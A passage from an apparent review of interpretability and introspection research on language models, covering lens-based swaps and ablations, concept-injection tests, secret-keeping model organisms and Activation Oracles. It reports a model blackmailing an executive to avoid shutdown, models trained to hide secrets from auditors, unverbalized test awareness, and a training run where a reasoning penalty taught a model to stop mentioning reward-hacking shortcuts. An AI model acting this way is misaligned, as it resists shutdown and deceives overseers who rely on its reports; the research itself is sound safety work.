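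The "spider" direction might still contain a little of "eight", so the swap could be changing the answer directly. If that were the whole explanation, swapping "spider" for "ant" should work in the same layers as swapping "eight" for "six". But swapping the middle step took effect earlier, by about 17% of the model's depth.

The same swap can also change the answers to different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed Sonnet's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials (40%) with countries, months, animals and numbers, including 42 of the 48 country trials but none of the number trials. Either the model calculates with small numbers in some other form, or the lens has the wrong directions for them.

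### Information that a model uses without reporting it

A model can also do without the verbalizable part. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight short passages with four tasks each, and swapped the name of the passage's language for another at the positions of the question. With a Spanish passage and a swap to French, the model did the following:

| Task | Normal answer | After the swap |
| --- | --- | --- |
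| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | Yes | Yes |

(For the last task, they had inserted a French sentence into the passage.)

"Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all four tasks, so a lens or a probe alone would not have shown that the model used the word in only two of them. The swap didn't change the hidden states of the passage itself, so the model could still use those to continue in Spanish. The experiment shows that continuing the text doesn't depend on the label at the question, but the label might still matter elsewhere.

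With line lengths, the label itself comes and goes. When a model continues a text that has a fixed line width, it has to keep track of the number of characters to break lines in the right place. The researchers tested this with 11 passages. In one of them, the correct count was 46:

| Task | Numbers in the lens | Normal answer | After swapping the forties for the sixties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
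| Continue the passage | none | a line break at about the right column | no change |
| Give the line length | at 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | at more than 20 positions | F | S |

Swapping the number unsurprisingly failed to move the line break, since the lens showed hardly any number to swap. The model still broke the line correctly without one, so it must have had some measure of length in a form the lens couldn't detect. It produced the number only when a question required it.

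### What this implies for cues

A cue placed before a text can change how the model represents the text. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word before the passage, the model supplied an adjective, but "adjective" never appeared in the lens. When they instead asked for the part of speech, "adjective" appeared at three positions in the passage. A correct answer about the part of speech therefore doesn't show that the model would have represented the label without being asked for it.

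A tester could check whether a line length was already verbalizable by putting the question after the passage instead, then reading the lens both at the passage's positions and after the question. If the number appears only after the question, the cue probably helped turn information the model already had into a reportable form. This matters for tests like Shin's because a model that answers correctly about a collapsed lung after a nodule work-up may have had the finding in verbalizable form all along, or only once someone asked.

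The cue should also avoid naming the answer, because just mentioning a concept in the prompt made it appear in the lens on most trials. If the prompt asked about a collapsed lung, for example, finding "collapse" in the lens would mean very little.

Another experiment shows that a named concept can be misleading. When researchers told the model to imagine that some JavaScript was written in Python, "python" appeared much higher in the lens. They had also removed the verbalizable part of a probe for Python code, and the instruction hardly changed this probe's reading, whereas real Python code moved such probes by three to six standard deviations. The instruction had evidently added a label without changing how the model represented the code.

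The absence of a label is equally hard to interpret. In the line-break task, the model's correct line breaks show that it had information about the line's length, but an auditor who looked only at the lens would have concluded that it did not. A good test therefore needs both a question about the information and a task that depends on it.

### Removing the verbalizable part

Swaps change one concept at a time. Gurnee and colleagues also tested what models can do without most of their verbalizable content, by removing the ten strongest word directions at every position over a range of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was about to produce, so that the removal wouldn't simply prevent it from answering.

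The strongest version of this ablation brought accuracy on two-step questions close to zero. Sonnet could still judge whether a review was positive, find an answer in a passage and answer multiple-choice exam questions about as well as before, but it did worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 at translation, analogies, summaries and open trivia questions. Its performance on mathematics fell much less when it could write out its steps, presumably because it could then read intermediate results from its own text.

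The results don't fit neatly with the researchers' description of the surviving tasks as automatic and the others as flexible. Anthropic's plain-language summary lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't involve the verbalizable part, yet the trivia scores fell. The question format may also matter, because multiple-choice questions need only recognition, which a model might manage with information it can no longer put into words. Asking about the same facts with and without answer choices would test this.

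Ablation can also separate representing a concept from saying it. In one test item, a sentence implied France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and the model was told to name either that country or a different one. Across 63 such items, removing the implied concept from the early part of the verbalizable layers barely affected how well the model could name it. But when the model was supposed to avoid the concept, the removal made it about five times as likely to name it. The model apparently needs a verbalizable representation of France to avoid saying "France". Something similar may happen when a model withholds information, though here the instruction was open and the task harmless.

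In a safety test where Sonnet could blackmail an executive who was about to shut it down, it did so in none of 180 runs. After the researchers removed representations of words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation" from its hidden states, it did so in 13. The share of runs in which it wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, points out in an invited commentary that the removal may only have made the model less likely to write these words, and what it writes affects what it does next. If so, the experiment provides less evidence about whether the model recognizes a test without saying so.

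### Replications on an open model

Nanda and two colleagues repeated several of the experiments on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, before the paper came out. Swaps had a "weak but positive" effect on reports. Tests with poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because the team made errors or because the model is weaker. On two-step questions, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the middle step. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and that they used pairs, such as France and Paris, that the model represents in closely related directions. He still considers the main claim convincing, partly because of evidence from Claude that the middle step takes effect in earlier layers.

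Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, got stronger results from the same Qwen model:

| Experiment | Claude | Qwen3.6-27B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swapped word reaches the top five reports | 88% | 69% |
| Swapped middle step changes the answer | 54–70% | 52% |
| One swap works across different questions | 40% | 42% |
| Language name is in the lens | in all four tasks | only when relevant to the question |
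| Line length is in the lens | when a question needs it | 9% when asked, 0% when not |

Wang and Reid followed the original protocol and scoring. Their 42% comes from 192 trials and has a 95% interval of 35 to 49%, so small differences mean little. The line-length result, which matters a lot for designing cues, clearly failed to replicate on Qwen but did appear in Ouro, a small model that runs the same layers four times. Qwen may be bad at counting characters, which would leave little for the lens to detect. With language names, however, Qwen showed the same kind of dependence on the question, which Claude had not shown. These results give some support outside Claude for the idea that a question can make information verbalizable, but the information affected seems to vary between models.

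The ablation result was also weaker. When Wang and Reid removed ten word directions chosen to reconstruct each hidden state, Qwen kept 64% of its correct answers, compared with 97% when they removed ten random word directions.

### What the lens can miss

The lens has one direction for each token, but many concepts need more than one token. In the blackmail test, it showed "black" instead of "blackmail". Gurnee and colleagues built a version for longer words by averaging hidden states from passages that lead up to each word, but this version, like the tuned lens, tends to skip intermediate steps and show the answer. Even a perfect list of words would leave out how they are related, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a question, a false belief or a story.

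Averaging also makes the directions approximate. According to *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), most of the effect the Jacobian measures comes from nearby positions and a few particular tokens, and the rest adds noise to the average. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) finds that the lens favours features that change slowly across layers and positions and are closely tied to the output. In roughly the first third of Claude's layers, the lens shows nothing coherent, which could be a fact about the model or a failure of the method.

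The way the lens selects directions also complicates the comparison with a workspace. It picks directions that affect the output, so one would expect them to have unusually wide effects inside the model too. In another commentary, Butlin and colleagues accept that Claude has a set of representations it can report and reason with, but they are less sure that these form a single system with shared rules for what gets in, as global workspace theory requires. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) adds that the finding concerns a single pass through the layers, so it doesn't establish the feedback loops that several theories of consciousness require.

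Wang and Reid raise the most serious objection for anyone looking for latent knowledge. They argue that the lens measures only influence on the output, so it can't detect information that a model holds but isn't currently using to produce the next token. If they're right, an empty reading can't show that the model lacks the information.

That seems too strong, because the lens uses an average over many texts and so should detect an idle concept as long as the model stores it in the direction that usually affects the output. When Sonnet was told to think about citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence, "orange" ranked at the top of the lens's output. In Wang and Reid's own version of the test with Qwen, the topic appeared 38% of the time when the model was told to focus on it, and 7% otherwise. The lens will still miss idle information that a model stores in some other form, as it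 missed the line length.

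## Asking models about states placed inside them

If a model says that it is thinking about bread, experimenters usually have no way to check. To get a report they can check, they make a known change to the model's hidden states. They then ask the model whether it notices anything, and compare its answers with those from trials in which they changed nothing.

### Concept injection

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested nine Claude models in this way, in a study that Anthropic first published in 2025. To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded the hidden state just before the model answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. Concept injection means adding this vector, v, to the hidden states at one layer:

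altered hidden state = h + α × v

Here α is the injection strength. The prompt told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it and would do so on half the trials. It then asked whether the model detected one and, if so, what it was about.

An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought before mentioning the word, and named the right concept. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials and gave no false alarms in 100 sham trials. If we add half a count to the zero, the formulas given earlier put both sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c) at about 1.7. On these figures, the model distinguishes the two kinds of trial fairly well but is strongly biased towards answering no. Some older Claude models did better in versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals, which also suggests such a bias, although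 other versions trained this way gave many false alarms.

The model can report detecting nothing even when the injected vector has affected its output. After an injection of "ocean", it answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it is accurate and depends causally on the state it describes. The state must also influence the report internally, not through text the model has already written, and the model must represent the state as its own. This last condition is the hardest to test. If an experimenter pushes a model towards the word "love" and asks what it is thinking about, it can answer "I am thinking about love" without introspecting. A yes-or-no question is better because a push towards "love" would not obviously make the model say "yes", but Lindsey accepts that this is only indirect evidence.

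### Other reasons to say yes

An injection might make a model more likely to say "yes" to anything. Lindsey checked this with unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in "yes" answers. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) asked two of the largest open models questions closer to the original one. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B claimed to detect an injection in 53.9% of its coherent answers, and in none of 30 sham trials. But at that layer and a high strength, 29% of the time it also said that it felt as though it had hands. Asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, it said yes 16.3% of the time.

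Detection was more frequent than either, so a bias towards answering "yes" doesn't fully explain it. At many other layers, though, the altered model was just as likely to report an injection in a different model as in itself.

Sham trials can't reveal this problem. Signal detection theory assumes that the criterion for saying yes is the same on both kinds of trial, but an injection may lower it only on the trials that contain a signal. The hit rate then rises, the false-alarm rate stays at zero, and d′ comes out too high. A better baseline is how often the model says yes, during an injection, to a similar question whose answer is no.

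A model might also detect that something is wrong without identifying what it is. Qwen named the right concept in at most 13.9% of answers at any layer, and about 75% of its 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". It also named the concept much less often when the injection stopped before the answer began. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect an anomaly, and that they name the right concept mainly because the injection makes them likely to talk about it.

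### Privileged self-access

Models can also infer things about themselves from their own text, as any reader could. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue that this shouldn't count as introspection, just as reading a thermometer doesn't count as feeling feverish. By their definition, a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of compute or less. They call this advantage privileged self-access.

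Song and colleagues tested whether models can judge their own temperature, the setting that controls randomness. Comsa and Shanahan had proposed in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) that a model can introspect by writing a sentence and correctly judging its own temperature from it. Song and colleagues had four models write factual or crazy sentences. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. They judged their own temperature no better than other models did from the same sentence, and neither did better than guessing.

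The models probably couldn't have done better, because temperature takes effect only after the last layer, so no hidden state records it. Comparing a model with an outsider is a good method, but using it to test reports of temperature provides little evidence about states that a model does represent.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested whether 21 open models could consult their own probabilities. The researchers recorded which of two sentences each model assigned a higher probability, and asked the model which was better English. If a model could consult its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match the probabilities of a very similar model, such as a copy trained from a different random start. The researchers found no such advantage.

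### Eight open models at chance

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, combined several controls in one design. While a model worked on an ordinary benchmark question, Ferrara altered its internal computation, then asked whether anything had changed and how confident it was. Three other conditions provided comparisons:

| Condition | What happens | What it tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
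| Sham | Ferrara alters nothing | whether the model says yes regardless |
| Damage-matched random change | a random vector disturbs the next-token probabilities as much as the real change does | whether the model registers only damage |
| Text-only observer | an unaltered copy of the model sees only the visible text | whether the text gives the change away |

None of the eight models, which had 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, distinguished altered trials from sham trials. In the largest set of runs, with 11,216 pairs of trials, the answers had an AUC of 0.5007, almost exactly chance. Ferrara calculates that any real advantage is smaller than 0.15 percentage points.

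This bound is less informative than it looks because all 11,216 pairs come from two models that hardly varied their answers. In a smaller set of runs that covered all eight models, Qwen2.5-7B never reported a change on altered or sham trials, while Mistral-7B reported one on 95% of altered trials and 90% of sham trials. A constant answer has an AUC of 0.5 no matter what the model represents, as with the small model that answered YES to every logic question. The smaller set also came out at chance overall, but it has only 508 pairs.

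The random changes gave a more surprising result. In seven of the eight models, they led to more reports of a change than the real alterations did. Phi-4 reported a change 58.0% of the time after a random vector and 29.5% after a real alteration, which was close to its rate when nothing had happened. Its answers evidently did respond to some disturbances, just not to the ones Ferrara was testing. (The damage match was close only for Qwen2.5-7B. Mistral's random change was about 40% too disruptive, and the other six models got vectors matched only for length.)

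To show that the method could detect a good report, Ferrara fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to report random vectors. The copy reported all 100 new vectors and gave no false alarms in 100 sham trials. Probes also separated altered from sham trials in both models tested, with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy at the altered layer and no errors at later layers.

Ferrara concludes that the failure lies between the internal state and the report. That's plausible, but the probes averaged the hidden states over all positions in the prompt. They could therefore succeed even if the information never reached the last position.

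### Confidence as a second report

Qwen2.5-7B always answered that nothing had changed, but its stated confidence in that answer averaged 0.86 on sham trials and 0.62 on altered ones. Confidence separated the two kinds of trial with an AUC of 0.647 (95% interval 0.572 to 0.723), or a d′ of about 0.5. The confidence ratings of people who denied noticing the red line were informative in a similar way.

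A tester who can't see a model's answer scores can still ask for a confidence rating, so this second channel is useful in practice. But the evidence for it is thin. Qwen's result was the largest of eight, and Ferrara did not correct for selecting it. The alteration might also lower the model's confidence about everything. Asking the altered model how sure it is of an unrelated fact would test this.

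### A document that strengthens a faint signal

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first turn of a conversation, then stopped the injection and asked the model about it in the second turn. They measured the probability of "yes" instead of reading the model's answer. The injection could affect the second turn only through the key-value cache. The text of the first turn was the same with and without an injection, so it contained no evidence of one.

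| Added to the prompt | Probability of "yes", no injection | Probability of "yes", injection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| A document on how models could introspect | 0.8% | 39.9% |

The document explained how later positions can draw on earlier states, and included the abstract of Lindsey's study. It seems to have strengthened the effect of the injection, which raised the log-odds of "yes", ln[p ÷ (1 − p)], by about 0.4 without the document and 4.4 with it. If the document had only made the model more likely to say yes in general, it would have added the same amount to the log-odds in both columns. With the same question, other documents of similar length helped much less.

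The explanation isn't essential, though. When the researchers asked more vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", the model reached 84% accuracy after a page of meaningless filler. It could perhaps answer that question from the concept's prominence alone, without detecting an injection. In Llama-3.3-70B, the document instead lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

The model's answers to easy control questions barely changed. But its answers to questions it often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 percentage points, and in several conditions they shifted more than its answers to the question about injections. Part of the effect may therefore be a push towards "yes" that appears only when the model is unsure.

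The logit lens showed the signal building up late in the network. With the document, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues don't know why. One possibility is that post-training teaches models to deny having internal states. They cite *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, in which Macar, Yang and colleagues removed directions associated with refusal from another model's hidden states. This raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%.

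### Asking where the change was

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave three open models a list of ten tokens and injected a concept at one token or at none. The model had to name the position or answer "none", and only the first token of its answer counted. Average accuracy on trials with an injection was between 44% and 66%, compared with 10% for picking a position at random. On trials without an injection, the models correctly answered "none" 63% to 89% of the time. These are results for favourable cases, because the researchers had first selected the 300 concepts that each model located best.

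The researchers traced the answers to specific attention heads, the units that make up each layer's attention. A group of 32 heads in the middle layers affected whether the model named any position, and one or two heads in a later layer mostly determined which one. When they reset the middle group to its values from a clean run, the model tended to answer "none", even when the later heads still carried the position. This is unusually direct evidence that a model can hold information that one part of the readout keeps out of its report.

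Random vectors of the same length produced no more position reports than clean trials did. Zou and colleagues take this as evidence that the model isn't using a general detector of damage. But they had screened thousands of concepts for success and hadn't screened the random vectors. Vectors of the same length may also do different amounts of damage.

The location of a disturbance is also unusually easy to report. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered the hidden states of one of nine sentences in OLMo 3 32B, a base model, and asked the model which one. After only 8.4 billion tokens of training, the model answered at chance (11.1%), while a probe was right 98.3% of the time. By the end of training, the model was right 89.6% of the time. Even in a network with random weights, the probe reached 37.2%. So even an untrained transformer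 carries forward some information about where a disturbance occurred, and a model could learn to use that information without any wider ability to inspect itself.

### Whether the results conflict

| Study | What changed | Question | Measure | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lindsey | a concept | whether, and what | written answer | about 20% detected and named |
| Lederman and Mahowald | a concept | whether, and what | written answer | up to 53.9% detected, few named |
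| Ferrara | parts of the computation, with no concept to name | whether | written answer | chance |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | a concept, removed before the question | whether | probability of "yes" | 0.3% or 39.9%, depending on the prompt |
| Zou and colleagues | a concept at one token | where, or none | top-scoring label | 44–66% correct |
| Rubin and colleagues | a concept or random vector in one sentence | where | top-scoring label | 37.7% or 89.6%, depending on the layer |

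Most of the apparent disagreement comes from these differences. Ferrara's models always chose the highest-scoring token, so a rise in the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3% would never show in their answers. Even with random sampling, a tester would need roughly 39,000 trials of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise. Ferrara's alterations may also have had little effect on the word directions that Gurnee and colleagues found to drive reports.

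The form of the question matters too. Lindsey found no real detection in base models, but the base model that Rubin and colleagues tested located most changes made at the first layer. It had to pick a sentence, so it couldn't answer "no". Forced choice helped in the same way with people who denied noticing a line. The layer matters as much, since that model's accuracy was 89.6% for changes at the first layer but 37.7% for changes at the seventh.

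Studies disagree about whether models respond to the content of a state placed inside them or only to the disturbance it causes. Lederman and Mahowald's results suggest that models detect a disturbance whatever its content. Zou and colleagues found no response to random vectors, while Ferrara found more response to random vectors than to the real changes. Settling the question would require giving one model concepts and random vectors that disrupt it equally, without selecting either for success.

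### Injected pain

Another null result involves a state whose meaning the models could have named. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had found a direction in the hidden states of open models that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of sadness, fear and other feelings. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) added this direction to three models while they did neutral tasks, then asked them what, if anything, had changed. This tests only what models report, so it can't show whether they feel anything.

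Each model answered twice about the same transcript, once with the direction restored to its earlier hidden states and once from the text alone. The difference between the answers shows what the internal state adds. In 106 of 108 combinations of model, wording, emotion and dose, the state never led to a correct answer that the text alone had not. Qwen2.5-32B named the pain in none of 2,880 trials. Keeping the direction active during the question hardly helped. At about the original researchers' dose, pain was named in at most 1.9% of trials.

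At the last position before the report, a probe distinguished pain from sadness with 98 to 100% accuracy, so the information had reached the place where the answer forms, unlike in Ferrara's earlier study. The direction also changed behaviour. In a test where Qwen2.5-32B could either delete the user's photographs or turn on a desk lamp, it chose deletion 80 to 83% of the time with the pain direction added, compared with 16 to 29% with the sadness direction.

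"Pain" may be the wrong name for this state. When the models completed the phrase "I feel:" under the direction, they often wrote words such as "guilty" and "ashamed", and in 160 completions under various directions they never used a word for physical pain. A model that didn't choose "pain" from the list may therefore have been correct. But a wrong label can't explain why Qwen2.5-32B, without extra training, reported no change all 17,640 times.

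Ferrara also trained the smaller models to report the state, using transcripts whose text was identical in every condition. The trained models named the state correctly on all the held-out tasks. The training may have strengthened a weak path from the state to the answer or created a new one.

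## Testing elicitation on models trained to keep a secret

When researchers add a concept to a model's hidden states, they know what a correct report would be. They also know this when they teach a model a fact and train it to deny knowing that fact. They can then score any method for eliciting the fact, which they can't do with a released model that may or may not be hiding something.

### Three models with a known secret

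Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, built three kinds of secret-keeping model:

| Model | Secret | Behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taboo | a word, such as "gold" | hints at the word but never says it |
| User Gender | whether the user is male or female | gives advice that fits the user's gender but denies knowing it |
| Side Constraint | an encoded instruction in the prompt, such as to reply in Polish | follows the instruction but won't reveal it |

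The secret word appeared nowhere in the Taboo model's training data, so the model had to infer it from 300 conversations full of hints. The Taboo and User Gender models hold their secrets in their weights, while the third model receives its secret in the prompt, encoded in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits.

All three models used their secrets. On tasks that required the secret, each scored about as well as the original model did with the secret in its prompt.

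In an earlier draft of the study, the training data for the Taboo and User Gender models contained no unrelated conversations. This biased the hidden states towards the secret, so methods that read hidden states did unrealistically well on the Taboo model. In the final version, unrelated samples outnumber those related to the secret by at least ten to one.

### Guessing the secret

The auditor in these tests is another language model, smaller than the one with the secret. It sees one prompt and answer, plus the elicitation method's output, and guesses the secret. It is told what kind of secret to look for, and it gets one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction. Cywiński and colleagues compare its success with and without that output.

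Some prompts were ordinary requests, where the answer itself contains clues. Others demanded the secret directly, and the models usually refused.

The best text-only methods gave the model a text to continue in which the secret would naturally come next, either by writing the start of its reply or by having it write the user's side of the conversation. A model that learned to keep a secret as an assistant may not keep it when writing as the user. With the direct prompts, these methods succeeded over 90% of the time on the gender and the instruction. They did poorly on the Taboo word because training had strongly suppressed the English word. Asking for the word in another language helped.

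The internal methods gave the auditor either words from the logit lens or features from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a hidden state into a small number of learned components. Both usually improved the auditor's guesses on ordinary requests. The same readings from the original model, before it learned any secret, didn't help, except slightly with the encoded instruction. This is a good control because it shows that the useful signal came from the secret rather than the prompt.

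The internal methods did worse when the model was asked directly for its secret, and barely helped with the Taboo word. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse to answer without retrieving its secret, so the hidden states during a refusal often don't contain it. In Gurnee and colleagues' experiment with France, by contrast, the model had to represent the country to avoid naming it. When a method finds no secret in the hidden states during a refusal, it may therefore be correct, even though the secret is still in the weights.

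### Activation Oracles

The logit lens returns a list of words and leaves the auditor to interpret them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, instead trained copies of a model to answer questions about the original's hidden states. To use such an oracle, a researcher runs the original model on a prompt and saves its hidden states from one layer. The researcher then writes a prompt for the oracle with one placeholder token for each saved state, followed by a question such as what the secret word is. After the oracle's second layer, each saved state v is added to the oracle's own state h at the matching placeholder:

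new state = h + ‖h‖ × (v ÷ ‖v‖)

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, so the formula scales v to the same length as h. The oracle then answers in ordinary language.

The oracle was trained on about a million examples, none of which came from a model with a secret. In some, it answered questions about the instructions the original model had received, such as what tone to use. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review was positive. In the rest, it predicted up to 20 tokens before or after the saved states, a task that needs no labels.

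The oracle still named the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier internal method. For the encoded instruction, the rates were 59% and 52%. The oracle matched or beat the best text-only methods on two of the three secrets, but fell well short on the instruction. It also tends to answer even when its confidence is low.

### Whose knowledge a description contains

An oracle that describes another model's hidden states is itself a language model with its own knowledge. Suppose the original model reads "United States" and the oracle, given the hidden states, correctly names the currency as the dollar. The hidden states may have contained "dollar", or they may have contained only "United States" and the oracle supplied the currency from its own knowledge.

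Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two methods for describing hidden states in words that predate Activation Oracles. An ordinary copy of Llama, given the original text and the question but no hidden states, averaged 64% on six kinds of factual question, the same as a trained describer that had the hidden states. With another model, text alone did better, at 68% against 61%. They also trained a model to reconstruct the text from hidden states, and answers based on the reconstruction were mostly about as good as the describers'.

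They then taught a model facts about invented people that the describer had never seen. In one version, each person's attributes fitted the stereotype suggested by their name. In a second version the attributes were shuffled, and in a third they were made up too. The trained describer's accuracy fell sharply:

| Attribute | Fits the name | Shuffled | Made up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Favourite board game | 42% | 1% | 0% |
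| Favourite music | 33% | 6% | 0% |
| Favourite food | 19% | 3% | 0% |

With the shuffled facts, the describer's answers matched the stereotypes better than they matched what the model had learned. This is strong evidence that the describer was recovering the name and guessing the facts from it.

In a larger version of the test on made-up facts, a linear probe identified the right attribute 25% of the time, against 10% for guessing, and the describers scored zero. The comparison favours the probe because it chose from at most ten labels, while the describers had to produce the made-up word unaided. Li and colleagues had also trained one of the describers on such facts beforehand. Its score of zero is odd if describers answer from what they learned in training, so something else may also have gone wrong.

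According to the critique, a describer should beat both a model that has only the visible text and one that has only text reconstructed from the hidden states. The proposed test would use facts that the original model has learned and the describer hasn't, and would include a simple probe for comparison.

### How far later work meets the controls

Karvonen and colleagues ran their own version of the test with invented people, giving the original model only a name. Oracles for the open models identified about 14% of the attributes, compared with about 5% for an untrained describer. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 identified 35%. The researchers shuffled the attributes so that stereotypes couldn't help, but an oracle could still sometimes guess them because they were real foods and sports. Running the same oracle on the original model before it learned the facts would show how often the oracle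 guesses correctly.

The Taboo result is the least vulnerable to the critique because the secret word was not in the prompt, so reconstructing the prompt would not reveal it. Karvonen and colleagues tested 20 words, so an oracle that always guessed the same one would score at most 5%. The encoded instruction is a much weaker test because the Base64 text is in the prompt and the oracle is a copy of a model that can already decode some Base64. The oracle could have reconstructed the encoded text and decoded it without reading anything the original model had worked out.

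In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) designed their training questions to address this problem. Another model cut a piece of written reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from the hidden states for that part. Training on these questions raised the oracle's chance-adjusted score on a new set of tests from 0.24 to 0.31, and further changes raised it to 0.44. On one task, the oracle had to explain why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. It scored 2.10 out of 5 with the hidden states of the last 50 tokens, and 1.26 with only the last token's. The 50-token score was higher than the model's own score when it was asked the same question with the full text.

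Oracles also have a readout of their own, which can fail. When asked whether a model's reasoning was sycophantic (aimed at pleasing the user), the original oracle usually answered "No" and was right only 50% of the time, but it had an AUC of 0.83. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. A negative answer from an oracle is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a better procedure to ask whether a model believes it is being tested. It compares the oracle's scores for "evaluation" and "deployment", and gives the two options in both orders.

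False positives are easier to reduce. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle for the Taboo word ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight attempts agreed. This left answers for 19.4% of the items, but 94.3% of them were right, compared with 46.6% without the filter. The filter would not remove errors the oracle makes consistently, such as defaulting to a stereotype.

### Descriptions that must rebuild the hidden state

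Many of the questions used to train an oracle need answers that researchers already know. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by training two models. One writes a description of a hidden state, and the other tries to rebuild the state from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt state close to the original. At the start, when the two models had learned only from summaries of texts, the descriptions accounted for 30 to 40% of the variance in the hidden states. This eventually rose to 60 to 80%.

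Accurate rebuilding doesn't guarantee a true description. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that a pair of models that started from implausible descriptions rebuilt the hidden states nearly as well as a normal pair, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible, so the two models can evidently use words as a private code. The training also doesn't rule out the problem Li and colleagues raised, because a good summary of the input text would also help rebuild the state.

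Intervening on the model's hidden state gives better evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", and the description of its hidden state mentioned rabbits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the description to mention a mouse, rebuilt a hidden state from each version, and added the difference between them to the model's own state. The model then changed its rhyme as intended about half the time.

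They also used the method to look for signs that the model suspected a test without saying so. Such signs were more common in test transcripts than in real use, and they became less common when the tests were made more realistic. A model that recognised tests would produce this pattern, but so would a describer that recovered the text and recognised the test itself. Steering and other independent checks therefore matter more here than how plausible the descriptions sound.

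### Withholding and failing to report

A trained secret is a poor test case for much of what a model fails to report. The Taboo model relies on its secret word to give every hint, so the information reaches the answer, and training has only blocked the model from saying the word. When a model can't match two points in a pair of pictures, the match may be decodable at the image positions but never reach the last position, where the answer forms. Writing the start of the answer for the model gets around a refusal, but it won't necessarily move the information to that position.

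Conversely, a method might be very good at finding a colour at the image positions and still do badly on the Taboo model, because a refusal often doesn't contain the word. Scores on secret-keeping models therefore may not predict which method works best on perception. Researchers could test an oracle directly on the two-picture task, since they know the right answer there too, but they would have to check that the oracle wasn't comparing the pictures itself.

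These secrets also come from a single short round of training. Cywiński and colleagues expect that secrets that arise more naturally could be spread more widely through a model and harder to extract.

### A penalty that taught a model to stop mentioning shortcuts

In one small training run at Google, a model learned to leave out some of the shortcuts it took, although nobody had given it a secret to keep. A penalty for shortcuts, meaning ways of scoring well without properly doing the task, accidentally covered the model's written reasoning too. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to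 36.4%.

These figures measure different things. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, there would have been 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, but those the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80, so the 61% drop would mostly mean that the model wrote less about each shortcut.

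In a similar run where the penalty didn't cover the reasoning, such words stayed about as frequent as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

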